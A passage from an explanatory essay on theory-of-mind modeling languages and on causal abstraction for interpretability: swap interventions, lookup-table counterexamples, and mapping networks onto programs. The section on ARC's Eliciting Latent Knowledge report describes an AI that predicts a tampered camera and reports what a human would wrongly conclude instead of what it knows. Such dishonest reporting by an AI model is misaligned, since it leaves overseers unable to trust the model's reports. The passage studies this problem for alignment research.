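Zoe: chooses(bar in Bars, wpp=exp(-price(bar)))
```

Here `wpp` stands for "with probability proportional to". The exponential makes better options more likely without making them certain. The first line on its own is a complete model of Ali. Adding the second gives a model of two people. With some invented distances and prices, they make these choices:

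| Bar | Distance | Price | Chance Ali goes | Chance Zoe goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tavern | 1 | 3 | 67% | 9% |
| Anchor | 2 | 2 | 24% | 24% |
| Crown | 3 | 1 | 9% | 67% |

They choose independently, so the chance that they end up in the same bar is 18%. A Bayesian network could represent this with one node for each person's choice.

Now suppose that Zoe wants to find Ali and doesn't care about price. She has to predict his choice before making her own:

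```
Zoe: thinks[ Ali: chooses(bar in Bars, wpp=exp(-distance(bar))) ]
Zoe: chooses(bar in Bars, wpp=exp(E[10 if bar == Ali.bar else 0]))
```

The first line puts a model of Ali inside the model of Zoe. In the second, meeting Ali is worth 10 to her, and `E` averages over her uncertainty about where he is. The Tavern is worth 6.7 on average, the Anchor 2.4 and the Crown 0.9, so she goes to the Tavern 98% of the time. She finds Ali 66% of the time. Always going to the Tavern would raise that only to 67%, because Ali sometimes goes elsewhere.

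### When Zoe learns from what she sees

Now suppose Zoe doesn't know where Ali works. He is equally likely to work at City Hall, where the distances are those in the table, or at the docks, where the Crown is the nearest bar and the Tavern the farthest. One evening she runs into him at the Tavern. The probability that he works at City Hall rises from 50% to 88%, because he would go to the Tavern 67% of the time from City Hall but only 9% of the time from the docks.

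If Zoe looks for Ali again the next day, she should expect a 60% chance of finding him at the Tavern. To predict where she will go, we have to work out what she has inferred about Ali's job. Chandra and colleagues say no single Bayesian network can represent this kind of nested inference, because our inference about Zoe contains her inference about Ali.

Strictly speaking, a network could make the same predictions if we calculated Zoe's inferences ourselves and stored the results in the table for her second choice:

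| Where Zoe saw Ali | Next day: Tavern | Next day: Anchor | Next day: Crown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tavern | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| Anchor | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| Crown | 1% | 3% | 96% |

But this network contains only the results of Zoe's reasoning. If Ali's employer moves or a fourth bar opens, somebody has to redo the nested calculation and replace the table. The memo program needs only the new distances. Chandra and colleagues' claim is therefore correct about the reasoning, though not about the predictions for one fixed situation. The difference grows with more levels of nesting, because memo also allows reasoning such as "Zoe thinks Ali thinks Zoe thinks".

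### Programs that a theory should rule out

Like memo, WebPPL can express nested inference, and nearly every memo statement has a WebPPL counterpart. Chandra and colleagues argue for a specialised language because WebPPL also accepts models that make no sense as descriptions of people.

In WebPPL, programmers often model a choice by drawing an option at random and giving more weight to runs in which it turns out well. This works for Ali. It is tempting to do the same for Zoe and give more weight to runs in which she meets him:

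```
ali_bar = random bar;   weight the run by exp(-distance(ali_bar))
zoe_bar = random bar;   weight the run by exp(10) if zoe_bar == ali_bar
```

Whichever bar Ali picks, one of Zoe's three options matches it. That option has a weight of e^10, or about 22,026, and the other two have a weight of 1 each. The program therefore gives a probability of 22,026 / 22,028, or 99.99%, that they meet, instead of 66%, as though Zoe knew which bar Ali had picked.

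WebPPL accepts the program because it doesn't distinguish the variables that Zoe controls from those she can only guess. In memo, every choice and every thought belongs to a named person. If the programmer makes the equivalent mistake by leaving out the `E`, Zoe would be acting on a choice of Ali's that she doesn't know, so memo gives an error message instead of running the program. Chandra and colleagues regard rules like this one as the content of the theory of mind.

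One difficulty is that people can easily imagine a mind reader. In the false-belief study described earlier, children heard a story about a character who found a toy as if psychic. A language that ruled out mind reading would leave them unable to follow the story. Chandra and colleagues allow that people may use different versions of the language for different minds, such as a machine or an all-knowing being. In that case, part of a person's theory of mind is knowing which version to use. The researchers have not yet formally described the range of possible versions.

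### Children and a smaller language

The same approach gives a new account of how children come to understand false beliefs. Chandra and colleagues describe a reduced language, memo-junior, which has `knows` but not `thinks` or `observes`. They apply it to another well-known test, in which a child looks inside a sweet box and finds a pencil. Three-year-olds usually predict that a friend who hasn't looked inside will say the box contains a pencil.

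In memo, we can write that the friend thinks the box contains sweets, but the closest we can get in memo-junior is that the friend knows what is in it, which leads to the child's answer. Memo-junior can still represent people with different desires. This fits another study, in which young children who preferred crackers gave broccoli to an adult who had shown that she liked it.

In the earlier account by Goodman and colleagues, the child adds a node for whether Sally could see the toy move. In Chandra and colleagues' account, the child adds a statement, `thinks`, that works for any belief about anything, including other beliefs. That would explain why a child who understands Sally's belief doesn't have to learn about belief again for sweet boxes. But Chandra and colleagues have not built a model that learns `thinks`. They suggest that children might get the idea from words such as "think",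 or by noticing a pattern in many of their programs.

Good fits to people's judgments can't show that memo is the right language, because a correct WebPPL program would give the same answers. Better evidence would come from the order in which children learn things, or from what people find hard to think about. Chandra and colleagues point out that `knows` is simpler than `thinks` and that programmers use it more, 87 times versus 43 in memo's 24 published examples. They compare this with evidence that people understand knowledge before belief. The comparison is suggestive, but adults wrote those examples, and they were choosing convenient code. Chandra and colleagues regard memo as one candidate among many, and not the best possible one.

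### Facts from outside the language

Memo contains no facts about bars, distances or prices, so these have to come from whoever writes the program or from another specialised language. One of Chandra and colleagues' examples combines memo with a physics simulator, and neither program contains the other's theory. In the example, a character jumps over a spot that the viewer can't see. The simulator works out where each possible jump or slide would take the character, with and without a wall. Memo then infers that there is probably a wall, because jumping takes effort and the character would not have jumped without one.

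To show where everyday facts might come from, Chandra and colleagues built a simple MSA that can write memo code. They told it that Travis, who lives in San Diego, had bought a plane ticket to visit a friend at one of the University of California's campuses, and asked whether Travis thought the friend studied at Irvine. The language model listed nine campuses and estimated how convenient it would be to drive, take the train or fly to each. If Travis chooses by the same rule as Ali, the resulting program lowers the probability of Irvine from 11% to less than 0.1%, since hardly anyone would fly such a short distance. When the question was only about driving times, the system wrote ordinary code instead of memo code. Chandra and colleagues demonstrated the system on a few problems and didn't compare its answers with people's.

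### Three possible targets

If people work anything like this, "the person's model" could refer to three things, and an abstraction map could take an AI's model to any of them. Kay's tournament shows how much the three differ.

| Possible target | What it contains |
|---|---|
| The small model for one situation | Variables for Kay's strength, effort and injury, and for the other athletes |
| The procedure that builds small models | Whatever lets the person recall that injuries matter and write this into a model |
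| The language the models are written in | General concepts such as belief and desire, but nothing about Kay or injuries |

The small model is the easiest to write down, and for many situations it could be a fixed causal graph. But the model changes with the question. It had no variable for Kay's shoulder injury until someone mentioned it, even though the person would have taken the injury into account as soon as they heard of it.

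The procedure covers situations the person has never considered, as Wentworth's argument about human values requires. However, the only working versions depend on a language model to decide what is relevant. A map from the AI's model to one of these versions would therefore lead to a second system whose knowledge is also hard to inspect.

The language is small enough to specify exactly, and it stays the same across situations. If we took it as the target, we would have to find which parts of the AI's model play the role of a belief or a choice, whoever the people are. We would still need a particular program written in that language to find what corresponds to Kay's shoulder.

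## Can an AI's model be mapped onto a fixed causal graph?

The small model of one situation, such as a block near the edge of a table, is the simplest of these three targets to map onto, as long as the number of objects stays the same.

The detailed model in the mapping is also a causal graph. Most current AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron computes a number, called its activation, from the activations in the previous layer, much as an SCM computes a variable from its causes. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that in this sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network. But we don't know which of its activations, if any, correspond to "the block is near the edge".

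### When two models agree

Rubenstein and colleagues proposed the standard formal definition of an abstraction map in 2017, and Beckers and Halpern refined it in 2019. In the version that Geiger and colleagues use, a state map, τ, translates complete states of the detailed model, and an intervention map, ω, translates the interventions that we permit on it. The main requirement, that intervening and abstracting give the same result in either order, is called interventional consistency. For every permitted intervention i:

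```
τ(outcome of the detailed model under i) = outcome of the coarse model under ω(i)
```

If the models involve chance, both sides are probability distributions instead of single outcomes.

The mapping must meet two further conditions. First, every state and intervention in the coarse model must correspond to at least one in the detailed model, so the coarse model has no unused states or interventions. Second, the intervention map must preserve inclusion. If one intervention places the block and another places it in the same spot and pushes it, the translation of the second must include the translation of the first.

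### One block near an edge

Suppose an AI's model of a block on a table has three variables.

```
Position = 0, 1, ..., 9
Push     = 0 or 2
Falls    = yes if Position + Push is at least 6, otherwise no
```

We can place the block anywhere and choose whether to push it, which gives 20 interventions.

A person might describe the block only as over the edge (positions 6 to 9) or not, which treats positions 0 and 4 as the same. But if we push the block from position 0, the total is 2 and it stays on the table, while from position 4 the total is 6 and it falls. Both interventions translate to "put the block where it isn't over the edge, and push it", and the coarse model can give only one answer. "Stays" is wrong for positions 4 and 5, and "falls" is wrong for positions 0 to 3. The best coarse model answers "stays" and is right on 18 of the 20 interventions, so it is not consistent with the detailed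 model.

A summary with three places passes.

| Place | Positions | Without a push | With a push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 0–3 | Stays | Stays (total 2–5) |
| Near | 4–5 | Stays | Falls (total 6–7) |
| Over | 6–9 | Falls | Falls (total 8–11) |

A given push has the same effect from every position within a place, so the coarse model gives the right answer to all 20 interventions. It would fail if we also allowed a push of 1, because the block would fall from position 5 but not from position 4, and we would have to split "near" in two. How much detail the target needs therefore depends on which interventions we allow.

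Allowing fewer interventions makes consistency easier to achieve. Suppose we can push the block but not place it, and every position is equally likely. The two-place summary is then consistent if its coarse model makes a pushed block fall from "not over" one time in three, since two of the six "not over" positions are near the edge. But that probability depends on how often the block starts in each position, and it would be wrong for a block that someone always left at position 4.

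Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, explain that Beckers and Halpern tightened the definition because a convenient choice of probabilities can hide a mismatch. The stricter version requires that, for every distribution over the detailed model's background factors, some distribution over the coarse model's background factors makes the two models agree. The two-place summary can still meet this test if its coarse model has a background factor that is on exactly when the block is at position 4 or 5. The model then still contains the difference between near and far, but no longer as a listed variable.

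### Giving each variable its own group

In a constructive abstraction, each high-level variable summarises its own fixed group of low-level variables. The groups cannot overlap, though some low-level variables may belong to none. The map from the block's position to "far", "near" or "over" is an example, with one low-level variable in each group.

Geiger and colleagues show that we can break any such map into three steps. Suppose the AI's model also stores the block's colour, and stores the block's position as two numbers, one for each bottom corner. We first ignore the colour, then combine the two numbers into a single variable, and finally merge that variable's values into three places.

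Merging can go wrong even in a tiny model. In one of their examples, X is 0 or 1 and Y is X + 2. If we merge the two values of X into one but leave Y unchanged, the coarse model can't determine whether Y is 2 or 3. The two-place summary of the block has the same problem.

### Swapping activations between two runs

We could check the block's model by trying all 20 interventions. A neural network has far too many possible states for this, and most combinations of activations never occur when it runs. So researchers often use interchange interventions, in which they run the network on two inputs and copy some activations from one run into the other.

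One of the standard test cases comes from psychology, where researchers have used it to study abstract thought in infants and other animals. The task is to look at two pairs of items and judge whether the pairs have the same relation. The answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no if only one of them does. An obvious way to solve it has this causal graph:

```
First pair matches? → Same relation? ← Second pair matches?
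```

Here is a simplified version of a network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand for this task, with each item coded as 0 or 1.

```
h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)     h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
h3 = max(0, x3 − x4)     h4 = max(0, x4 − x3)
y  = |(h1 + h2) − (h3 + h4)| − 0.99 × (h1 + h2 + h3 + h4)
answer = yes if y is at most 0, otherwise no
```

If the first pair matches, h1 and h2 are both 0; otherwise one of them is 1. We can therefore align "first pair matches?" with the group h1 and h2, and "second pair matches?" with the group h3 and h4. To test this alignment, we run the network on two inputs and copy h1 and h2 from the second run into the first.

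| Run | h1, h2 | h3, h4 | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: (0, 0) and (1, 0) | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.01 | No |
| Second: (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | No |
| First, with h1 and h2 from the second | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | −1.98 | Yes |

Both ordinary runs give "no", but the mixed run gives "yes". The causal graph predicts this because the swap changes "first pair matches?" from yes to no, so neither pair matches.

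Geiger and colleagues' own network handles three shapes instead of two digits. It has 81 possible inputs, so there are 6,561 ways to pair a first and second run when swapping one variable, and 531,441 ways to swap both variables from separate runs. They confirmed by computer that the network and the graph agree on all of them. When agreement is only partial, researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps where the network gives the answer the graph predicts.

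Networks that learn from examples rarely keep each variable in its own group of neurons. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, report that in a network trained on this task, researchers could not find separate groups of neurons for the two comparisons. They found the comparisons only after rotating the space of activations, that is, describing the same activations along different axes. For example, if one neuron stores the sum of two quantities and another stores their difference, neither neuron holds either quantity. Half the total of the two activations gives the first quantity, and half their difference gives the second. To intervene on the first quantity alone, we have to change both neurons.

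Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation automatically. It starts with a guess and adjusts the rotation until swaps in the rotated space produce the answers the graph predicts. Geiger, Harding and Icard list studies that have used linear maps like this one to look for variables in language models, in tasks such as arithmetic, factual recall and tracking which description belongs to which object.

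In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on pairs with a network of three 16-neuron layers, which answered more than 99% of ordinary questions correctly. When they used a rotation, swaps in the earlier layers matched the graph much better than those in the third layer. On its own, this result suggests that the network makes the two comparisons early and has combined them by the third layer.

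### A lookup table that matches two different graphs

The result changes if we allow maps more complicated than rotations. To see why, suppose a program solves the task about pairs without comparing anything. It packs the four digits into one number from 0 to 15 and looks up the answer in a 16-entry table.

```
code   = 8 × x1 + 4 × x2 + 2 × x3 + x4
answer = table[code]
```

We can still map this program onto the graph. The map unpacks the code into four digits, works out whether each pair matches, and keeps x1 and x3 so that no information is lost. To change "first pair matches?", it flips x2 and packs the digits back into a code. For instance, code 2 stands for (0, 0) and (1, 0), and its table entry is "no". Changing the first pair to a mismatch gives (0, 1) and (1, 0), which is code 6, and its entry is "yes". This works for every code.

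The same program also matches a different graph, which first compares x1 with x3 and x2 with x4, and then checks whether the results agree. When the digits are 0 or 1, this procedure always gives the same answers as the original one, because both output "yes" exactly when the number of 1s is even. So one lookup table appears to carry out two different algorithms, although it carries out neither, because the map computes the comparisons in both cases.

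Sutter and colleagues prove that this problem is very general. If we place no limit on the map, we can align any network with any algorithm for the task, provided that:

- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as sentences can;
- every layer keeps enough information to recover the input;
- in every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible answer;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's steps;
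- the network solves the task.

The map is possible mainly because of the second and third conditions. Since a layer still contains the whole input, the map can itself calculate any variable of the algorithm. After a swap, the map can produce a pattern of activations that gives the answer the algorithm requires, because some pattern exists for each answer. Sutter and colleagues argue that real networks come close to meeting both conditions.

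### Aligning a graph with a random network

Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such maps, since the theorem proves only that they exist. They used a second, reversible neural network as the map. With this map, the drop in the third layer disappeared, and swaps matched the graph almost perfectly in every layer. The earlier conclusion about where the network makes its comparisons therefore depended on allowing only rotations.

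They then tried a network with random weights, which had learned nothing. The most complex map still reached an accuracy of more than 80%.

They found the same problem in language models from the Pythia family, in a task about who receives something. Given a sentence that introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned.

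| Pythia models | Can they do the task? | Match with the algorithm, using a complex map |
|---|---|---|
| All four sizes, with random weights | No | Perfect |
| Two smaller sizes, trained | No | Lower than with random weights |
| Two larger sizes, trained | Yes | Near perfect |

A model with random weights cannot have learned to track who gave what to whom, so the high accuracy must come from the map. Sutter and colleagues measured these accuracies on examples they had not used to train the map, so the map was not just memorising individual sentences.

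The one exception was an algorithm for the pairs task that copies the first item and works out everything else in a single step. Even the complex map matched it only about half the time, which is no better than guessing between two answers. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of their map, since the network did seem to contain the information about the first item. If they are right, a larger map would match this algorithm too.

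### Which maps should count?

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem long before, arguing that under a loose enough mapping, physical systems carry out computations that nobody would attribute to them. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that Sutter and colleagues have produced a stronger version of that argument. They reply that matching a graph under some map is necessary for a network to carry out the algorithm, but not sufficient. They argue that we also have to restrict which maps are allowed, and suggest judging the restrictions by how well the resulting explanations generalise and predict.

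The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. This rules out the lookup table, because checking whether two digits match is not a linear operation on the code. It also helps distinguish trained networks from random ones. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear maps came close to a perfect match only by the end of training, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. A match that appears only after a network has learned something is much better evidence about the network than one that was there from the start.

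The disagreement is about whether networks store information linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no trained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, but they describe small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that do. These networks use the direction of a pattern of activations to store a symbol's identity, and the size of the pattern to store the symbol's position in the sequence. Sutter and colleagues consider the evidence for non-linear storage strong. If they are right, allowing only linear maps will miss some variables that a network uses, while allowing every map will find variables that it doesn't use. They know of no principled way to choose a point in between. The same question went unsettled in an earlier debate about how complex to make a "probe" for reading information out of a network.

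Testing generalisation would help distinguish a network that compares items from a lookup table, if the new cases differed enough from the old ones. Suppose we learn a map using only circles and squares, and then show the network triangles. A network that compares items should still respond to swaps as the graph predicts, while a lookup table has no entries for triangles. More examples with circles and squares would not distinguish the two.

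Another proposal is to restrict the graph. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* recommends taking candidate algorithms from established rules of grammar and pronunciation. Similarly, we could take the graph from research on how people reason about falling objects. This would stop researchers from inventing a graph to suit their results. But the theorem applies to any algorithm, including one strongly supported by psychological evidence, so we would still have to restrict the map.

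### Testing the tests on simulated systems

Researchers also build coarse causal models of complex simulations. For example, an agent-based simulator that follows thousands of people as they catch and spread a disease can take a long time to run. In *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Complex Simulation Models*, Dyer and colleagues (2024) train a faster causal model, called a surrogate, to replace such a simulator. They found that surrogates trained in the usual way could give wrong estimates of a policy's effects, while those trained for interventional consistency stayed close to the simulator, at least for the interventions of interest.

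Researchers can also check the methods themselves on simulated systems that they already understand. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) assembled ten such systems, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, and a computer processor simulated down to its transistors. They paired each system with a coarse model that experts accept and with deliberately broken versions of that model. They then tested more than thirty ways to score these models as explanations of the systems. Only scores based on interventions reliably separated the accepted models from the broken ones.

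Interchange intervention accuracy, a popular measure, detected only two of the faults in six small experiments, each designed around a particular fault. One weakness is that it checks only the final answer, so it can miss a mistake in an intermediate variable.

Leaving a variable out of the map can also be a mistake. Suppose the AI's model of the block includes the tilt of the table, which the summary "far, near, over" ignores. If the table is level in every test, the summary passes, although a block at position 3 might slide off a tilted table. Méloux and colleagues therefore propose a score, the causal abstraction error, which detected all six faults. Computing it also involves changing the ignored variables and checking that nothing in the coarse model should have changed as a result.

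For most of the systems, about 30 randomly chosen interventions were enough to detect a broken explanation. The number needed depends mainly on how often the explanation fails. The two-place summary of the block is wrong for 2 interventions in 20, so the chance that 30 random tests all miss the fault is 0.9^30, or about 4%. If an explanation failed for only one intervention in a thousand, it would take about 3,000 tests to have a 95% chance of detecting the fault.

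The new score doesn't resolve the objection by Sutter and colleagues. Méloux and colleagues built all their maps by hand and acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived map could still pass. They also leave counterfactuals in models that involve chance for later work. A test that compares only the probabilities under each intervention couldn't distinguish the two houses with different kinds of pipe, although the houses differ in whether a frozen pipe would have frozen anyway.

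### Letting the network supply the graph

In all of this work, someone has to propose a graph before testing it. This is easy when the task is comparing two pairs of shapes, but hard for a network that predicts how proteins fold, because nobody knows what a good high-level account would look like. Saulus and colleagues try to learn the graph from the low-level variables alone.

Their method assumes that the low-level variables influence one another only through a small number of hidden factors. If 200 neurons are connected through three factors, we have to decide whether to draw each of 600 possible arrows from neurons to factors and 600 from factors to neurons, instead of 200 × 200 = 40,000 possible arrows between neurons. Saulus and colleagues prove that the factors form a causal abstraction of the low-level model. One neuron can contribute to several factors, which a constructive abstraction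 doesn't allow.

To recover the factors from data, the researchers must also assume that each factor has some low-level variables that influence it and no other factor, and some that it alone influences. They don't have to know which variables these are. Under assumptions of this kind, any two solutions differ only in simple ways, such as how the factors are labeled. The researchers tested the theory on simulated systems where they knew the right answer, and also looked at what the method found in a network that does arithmetic.

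This avoids forcing a favourite graph onto a network. But it finds the factors that best organise the network's own calculations, and a person may have no corresponding concepts. To know whether the network's state includes "the block is near the edge", we still need a second map from the factors to the person's graph. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note that two consistent maps can be joined into one consistent map, so finding the factors first could make the second map easier to find.

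### A diamond in a vault

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera will show. A thief might take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place. The AI could use its knowledge of the theft to make its predictions, but a person looking at the screen would see nothing wrong. The problem is to train the AI to report what it knows.

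As a simplification, the report treats both the AI and the person as reasoning with Bayesian networks. The AI's network is larger and uses different variables. The person's network has nodes for things like whether the diamond is in the vault, and the person's questions are about the values of those nodes. The part of the AI that answers questions could translate from the AI's network into the person's, or it could work out what the person would conclude from the screen and say that. Both methods give the same answers whenever the person can check the truth, so training on those answers doesn't favour translation, which is the honest method.

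Interventional consistency might seem to solve this, since it looks at causes as well as answers. A very small version of the example shows why it may not. Suppose the person's graph has two nodes, and the screen shows a diamond exactly when the diamond is there:

```
Diamond present? → Screen shows a diamond?
```

The AI's model has an extra variable for whether somebody has faked the camera's picture. There are two ways to read the person's first node from this model. A literal map sets the node to "present" when the diamond is in the vault, whatever the camera shows. A loose map also sets it to "present" when the picture is a fake.

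| Diamond in the AI's model | Picture | Screen | Literal map | Loose map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There | Real | Diamond | Present | Present |
| There | Fake | Diamond | Present | Present |
| Gone | Real | Empty | Absent | Absent |
| Gone | Fake | Diamond | Absent | Present |

The literal map fails in the last row because, in the person's graph, the screen is empty when the diamond is absent. The loose map agrees with the graph in every row. It also counts as a constructive abstraction, since it groups the diamond with the picture and leaves the screen in its own group. If we chose between the maps by consistency, we would choose the loose map, which reports a stolen diamond as present. If nobody fakes a picture during testing, both maps agree with the graph in every test.

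The person's graph is at fault because it has no node for a faked picture. If we add one, the literal map passes. But a map that swaps the two causes, so that a faked picture counts as "the diamond", also passes, because either cause is enough to put a diamond on the screen. Another node, such as the reading on a scale under the diamond, would rule out the swap.

Each addition makes a false translation harder, but somebody has to think of each one before choosing the map. The report pictured the person's model as a Bayesian network, which assumes that the person already has a node for everything they will want to ask about. The evidence from Kay's tournament suggests that people add variables as they need them. Someone who learned that a thief had hung a photograph in front of the camera would take it into account at once, but the map would still lead to the graph they had before.

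## Can an AI's model be mapped onto a program?

A program can add objects to its model while it runs, so it is better than a fixed graph for modeling a person who keeps finding new things to ask about. But the map then has to specify what in the AI's model corresponds to each new object.

### A block that breaks in two

Suppose the AI's model of the table now describes the block as a wooden bar with four segments, A, B, C and D, at positions 3, 4, 5 and 6. Three joints hold the segments together. Anything centred at position 6 or beyond still falls. The bar's centre is at 4.5, so it stays on the table. The person wants no block to fall.

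Then a joint breaks.

| Broken joint | Left piece | Right piece | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A to D, centred at 4.5 | None | Nothing falls |
| Between A and B | A, at 3 | B to D, centred at 5 | Nothing falls |
| Between B and C | A and B, centred at 3.5 | C and D, centred at 5.5 | Nothing falls |
| Between C and D | A to C, centred at 4 | D, at 6 | D falls |

In the last case, a causal graph with a single node for the block's position cannot represent D. If the map computes that position by averaging the four segments, it gives 4.5 when the joint breaks, and the graph predicts that nothing will fall.

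Adding a spare node for another block doesn't solve the problem if each segment belongs permanently to one node. A is always in the left piece and D is always in the right piece, but B and C can be in either. Assigning A and B to the left block and C and D to the right block is correct only when the joint between B and C breaks. If the joint between A and B breaks instead, "push the right block one place" would translate to moving C and D to 6 and 7 while leaving B at 4, even though B is still joined to C.

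We could instead summarise all the segments and joints with a single variable whose value is the whole arrangement. Predictions would then be correct, but the blocks would no longer be separate variables, so to move one block we would have to specify where everything else is too.

### What the map has to add

A map onto a program therefore needs a grouping that depends on the state of the detailed model. For the bar, a short procedure is enough:

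```
start a block with segment A
for B, C and D, in turn:
    if the joint on its left is intact: add the segment to the current block
    otherwise:                          start a new block with it
```

This works for a bar of any length and any number of breaks. The person's program can then apply one rule to every block in the resulting list: a block falls if its centre is at 6 or beyond.

The map also needs a rule for when an object exists. The procedure above counts every piece as a block, but a person might call a single segment a splinter. If a block must have at least two segments, no block falls when D breaks off. The AI's model contains every fact about the wood, but those facts don't determine which rule the person has in mind.

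Finally, the map has to match changes in the detailed model with changes to objects. "Move the right block" means moving C and D in one state and B, C and D in another, so we can't list the affected segments in advance. Geiger and colleagues allow for this with a general kind of intervention called an interventional. It replaces a variable's equation with a new one that can depend on the old equation and the rest of the state. For each segment, the new equation could be "if this segment is in the right block, put it at its new place; otherwise, use the old equation".

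They single out sets of interventionals that behave like ordinary interventions. Changes to separate things must give the same result in either order, and a later change to the same thing must replace an earlier one. Moving the left block and moving the right block can meet these conditions, because the blocks share no segments.

So the theory can represent the breaking bar, but constructive abstraction, one of its most widely used versions, cannot, because its groups are fixed. Méloux and colleagues adopt this restriction throughout, so their error score would have to be extended before it could test a map for the bar. Dropping the restriction, however, makes it easier to build the kind of contrived map that matches any network to any algorithm, because a rule that chooses the groups can itself do a lot of computation.

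### Sorting a list of any length

Geiger and colleagues show that an abstraction can cover any number of items with an example about bubble sort, a simple method for putting a list in order. It goes through the list from left to right, compares neighbouring items and swaps them if the larger one comes first. It repeats this until nothing changes. Here is what it does to the list 3, 2, 1:

| | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 onwards |
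|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 2 | 1 | Blank |
| After pass 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Blank |
| After pass 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Blank |
| After pass 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Blank |

Their detailed model has a variable for every cell in this table, which continues forever to the right and downwards. It also has variables for the result of each comparison and for the item that each pass is carrying to the right. A list of three items uses three places, and the variables for all the other places have the value "blank", so one model covers lists of every length.

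The abstraction first removes the comparisons and the carried items from each pass, and computes each row directly from the row above. In pass 1, for example, the new item in place 2 is the smaller of the old item in place 3, which is 1, and the larger of the old items in places 1 and 2, which is 3.

It then removes the passes by merging all the cells below the input in each column into one variable, whose value is the column's whole history. For place 1, this is 2, 1, 1, 1 and so on. The columns now depend on each other in a circle, because their histories have to fit together as a single run of the algorithm. The last step replaces each history with the value it settles on, leaving a model with an unsorted list as its input and a sorted list as its output.

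After each step, we can no longer answer some questions. For example, once a column is a single variable, we can set its whole history, but we can't separately set the item in place 1 after pass 2. This doesn't matter if we only want to know whether the list ends up sorted.

The example shows that the theory isn't limited to a fixed number of objects. It helps less with the breaking bar, because its groups are still fixed. Place 1 always belongs to column 1, whatever the list contains. The number 3 starts in column 1 and ends in column 3, so a variable for "where the 3 is" would have to track it across groups.

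It also isn't evidence that anyone could find such a map in a trained network. Geiger and colleagues wrote the detailed model themselves, with a named variable for each step of the algorithm. In a network, we would have to discover which activations correspond to these variables, and whether they still do for longer lists.

### Abstracting programs that make random choices

Geiger and colleagues leave probability out of their theory, but a probabilistic program needs it. Computer scientists who analyse software have studied how to simplify such programs. In *Sound Abstraction and Decomposition of Probabilistic Programs* (2018), Holtzen, Van den Broeck and Millstein propose abstractions that are simpler probabilistic programs. They argue that graphs are often too coarse to capture a program's interesting properties.

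For example, suppose a program puts an unbroken block at a random position from 0 to 9 and pushes it two places. A simpler program could record only whether the block is over the edge.

```
Detailed program                      Simpler program

position = random, 0 to 9             over = flip(0.4)
position = position + 2               if not over: over = flip(1/3)
falls = (position is at least 6)      falls = over
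```

Both programs make the block fall 60% of the time, but the simpler one, like the earlier two-place summary, gives the wrong answer if we put the block at position 4. An abstraction that preserves probabilities is useful for analysing a program as it stands, but a map from an AI's model to a person's also has to give the right answers under interventions.

### Where a network stores a variable

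Programs keep track of which value belongs to which variable, and researchers have looked for something similar in transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It keeps a separate set of activations for each token and updates them layer by layer. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones.

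Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer to find the value of a variable in a short program. Here is a shortened example:

```
1  k = 7
2  d = k
3  m = 4
4  b = m
5  c = b
6  #c:
```

The last line is a query for the value of c, which is 4. Finding it takes three steps: from c to b, from b to m, and from m to 4. The programs in the study had 17 lines, took up to four steps to solve, and contained other chains of variables as distractions. After training, the network gave the correct answer for more than 99.9% of new programs.

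To see how, the researchers changed the number at the start of the chain, for example from 4 to 9, and ran the network again. They then copied activations from this run into the original one, a few at a time, to find which ones made the network answer 9. For most programs, the number travelled along the chain. In the example, it would move from the end of line 3 to the end of line 4, then to the end of line 5, and finally to the question.

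No fixed set of activations stores the value of c, because c's chain would run through different lines in another program. Wu and colleagues therefore followed the chain in each program to choose where to intervene, so the grouping depends on the state. At these places, they found 10 directions in the activations that stored the number and 26 that stored the variable's name. Swapping only the number directions had the intended effect 92% of the time, and swapping only the name directions did 87% of the time.

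These are strong results, but they depended on the researchers knowing each program, which let them find its chain without using the network. Nobody has a written program for the situations an AI will meet in the world, so the map would have to locate the right places from the activations alone.

The network also learned more than one method. Early in training, it got 56% of answers right, largely by picking a number from the first two lines. It later learned to follow chains but kept using the shortcut when the answer was on line 1. When the researchers tested it on chains of up to 13 steps, it remained accurate unless the answer was on one of the first two lines. The shortcut also failed when programs were much shorter or longer than those in training. A target program that only follows chains would misdescribe the network in these cases. A better one would need an "if" statement for answers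 on line 1.

Chains of 13 steps are well beyond the four steps in training, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't follow a chain of unlimited length in a single pass. It can get around this by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back. A map for a long calculation might then have to cover the written text as well as the activations.

### Keeping track of boxes

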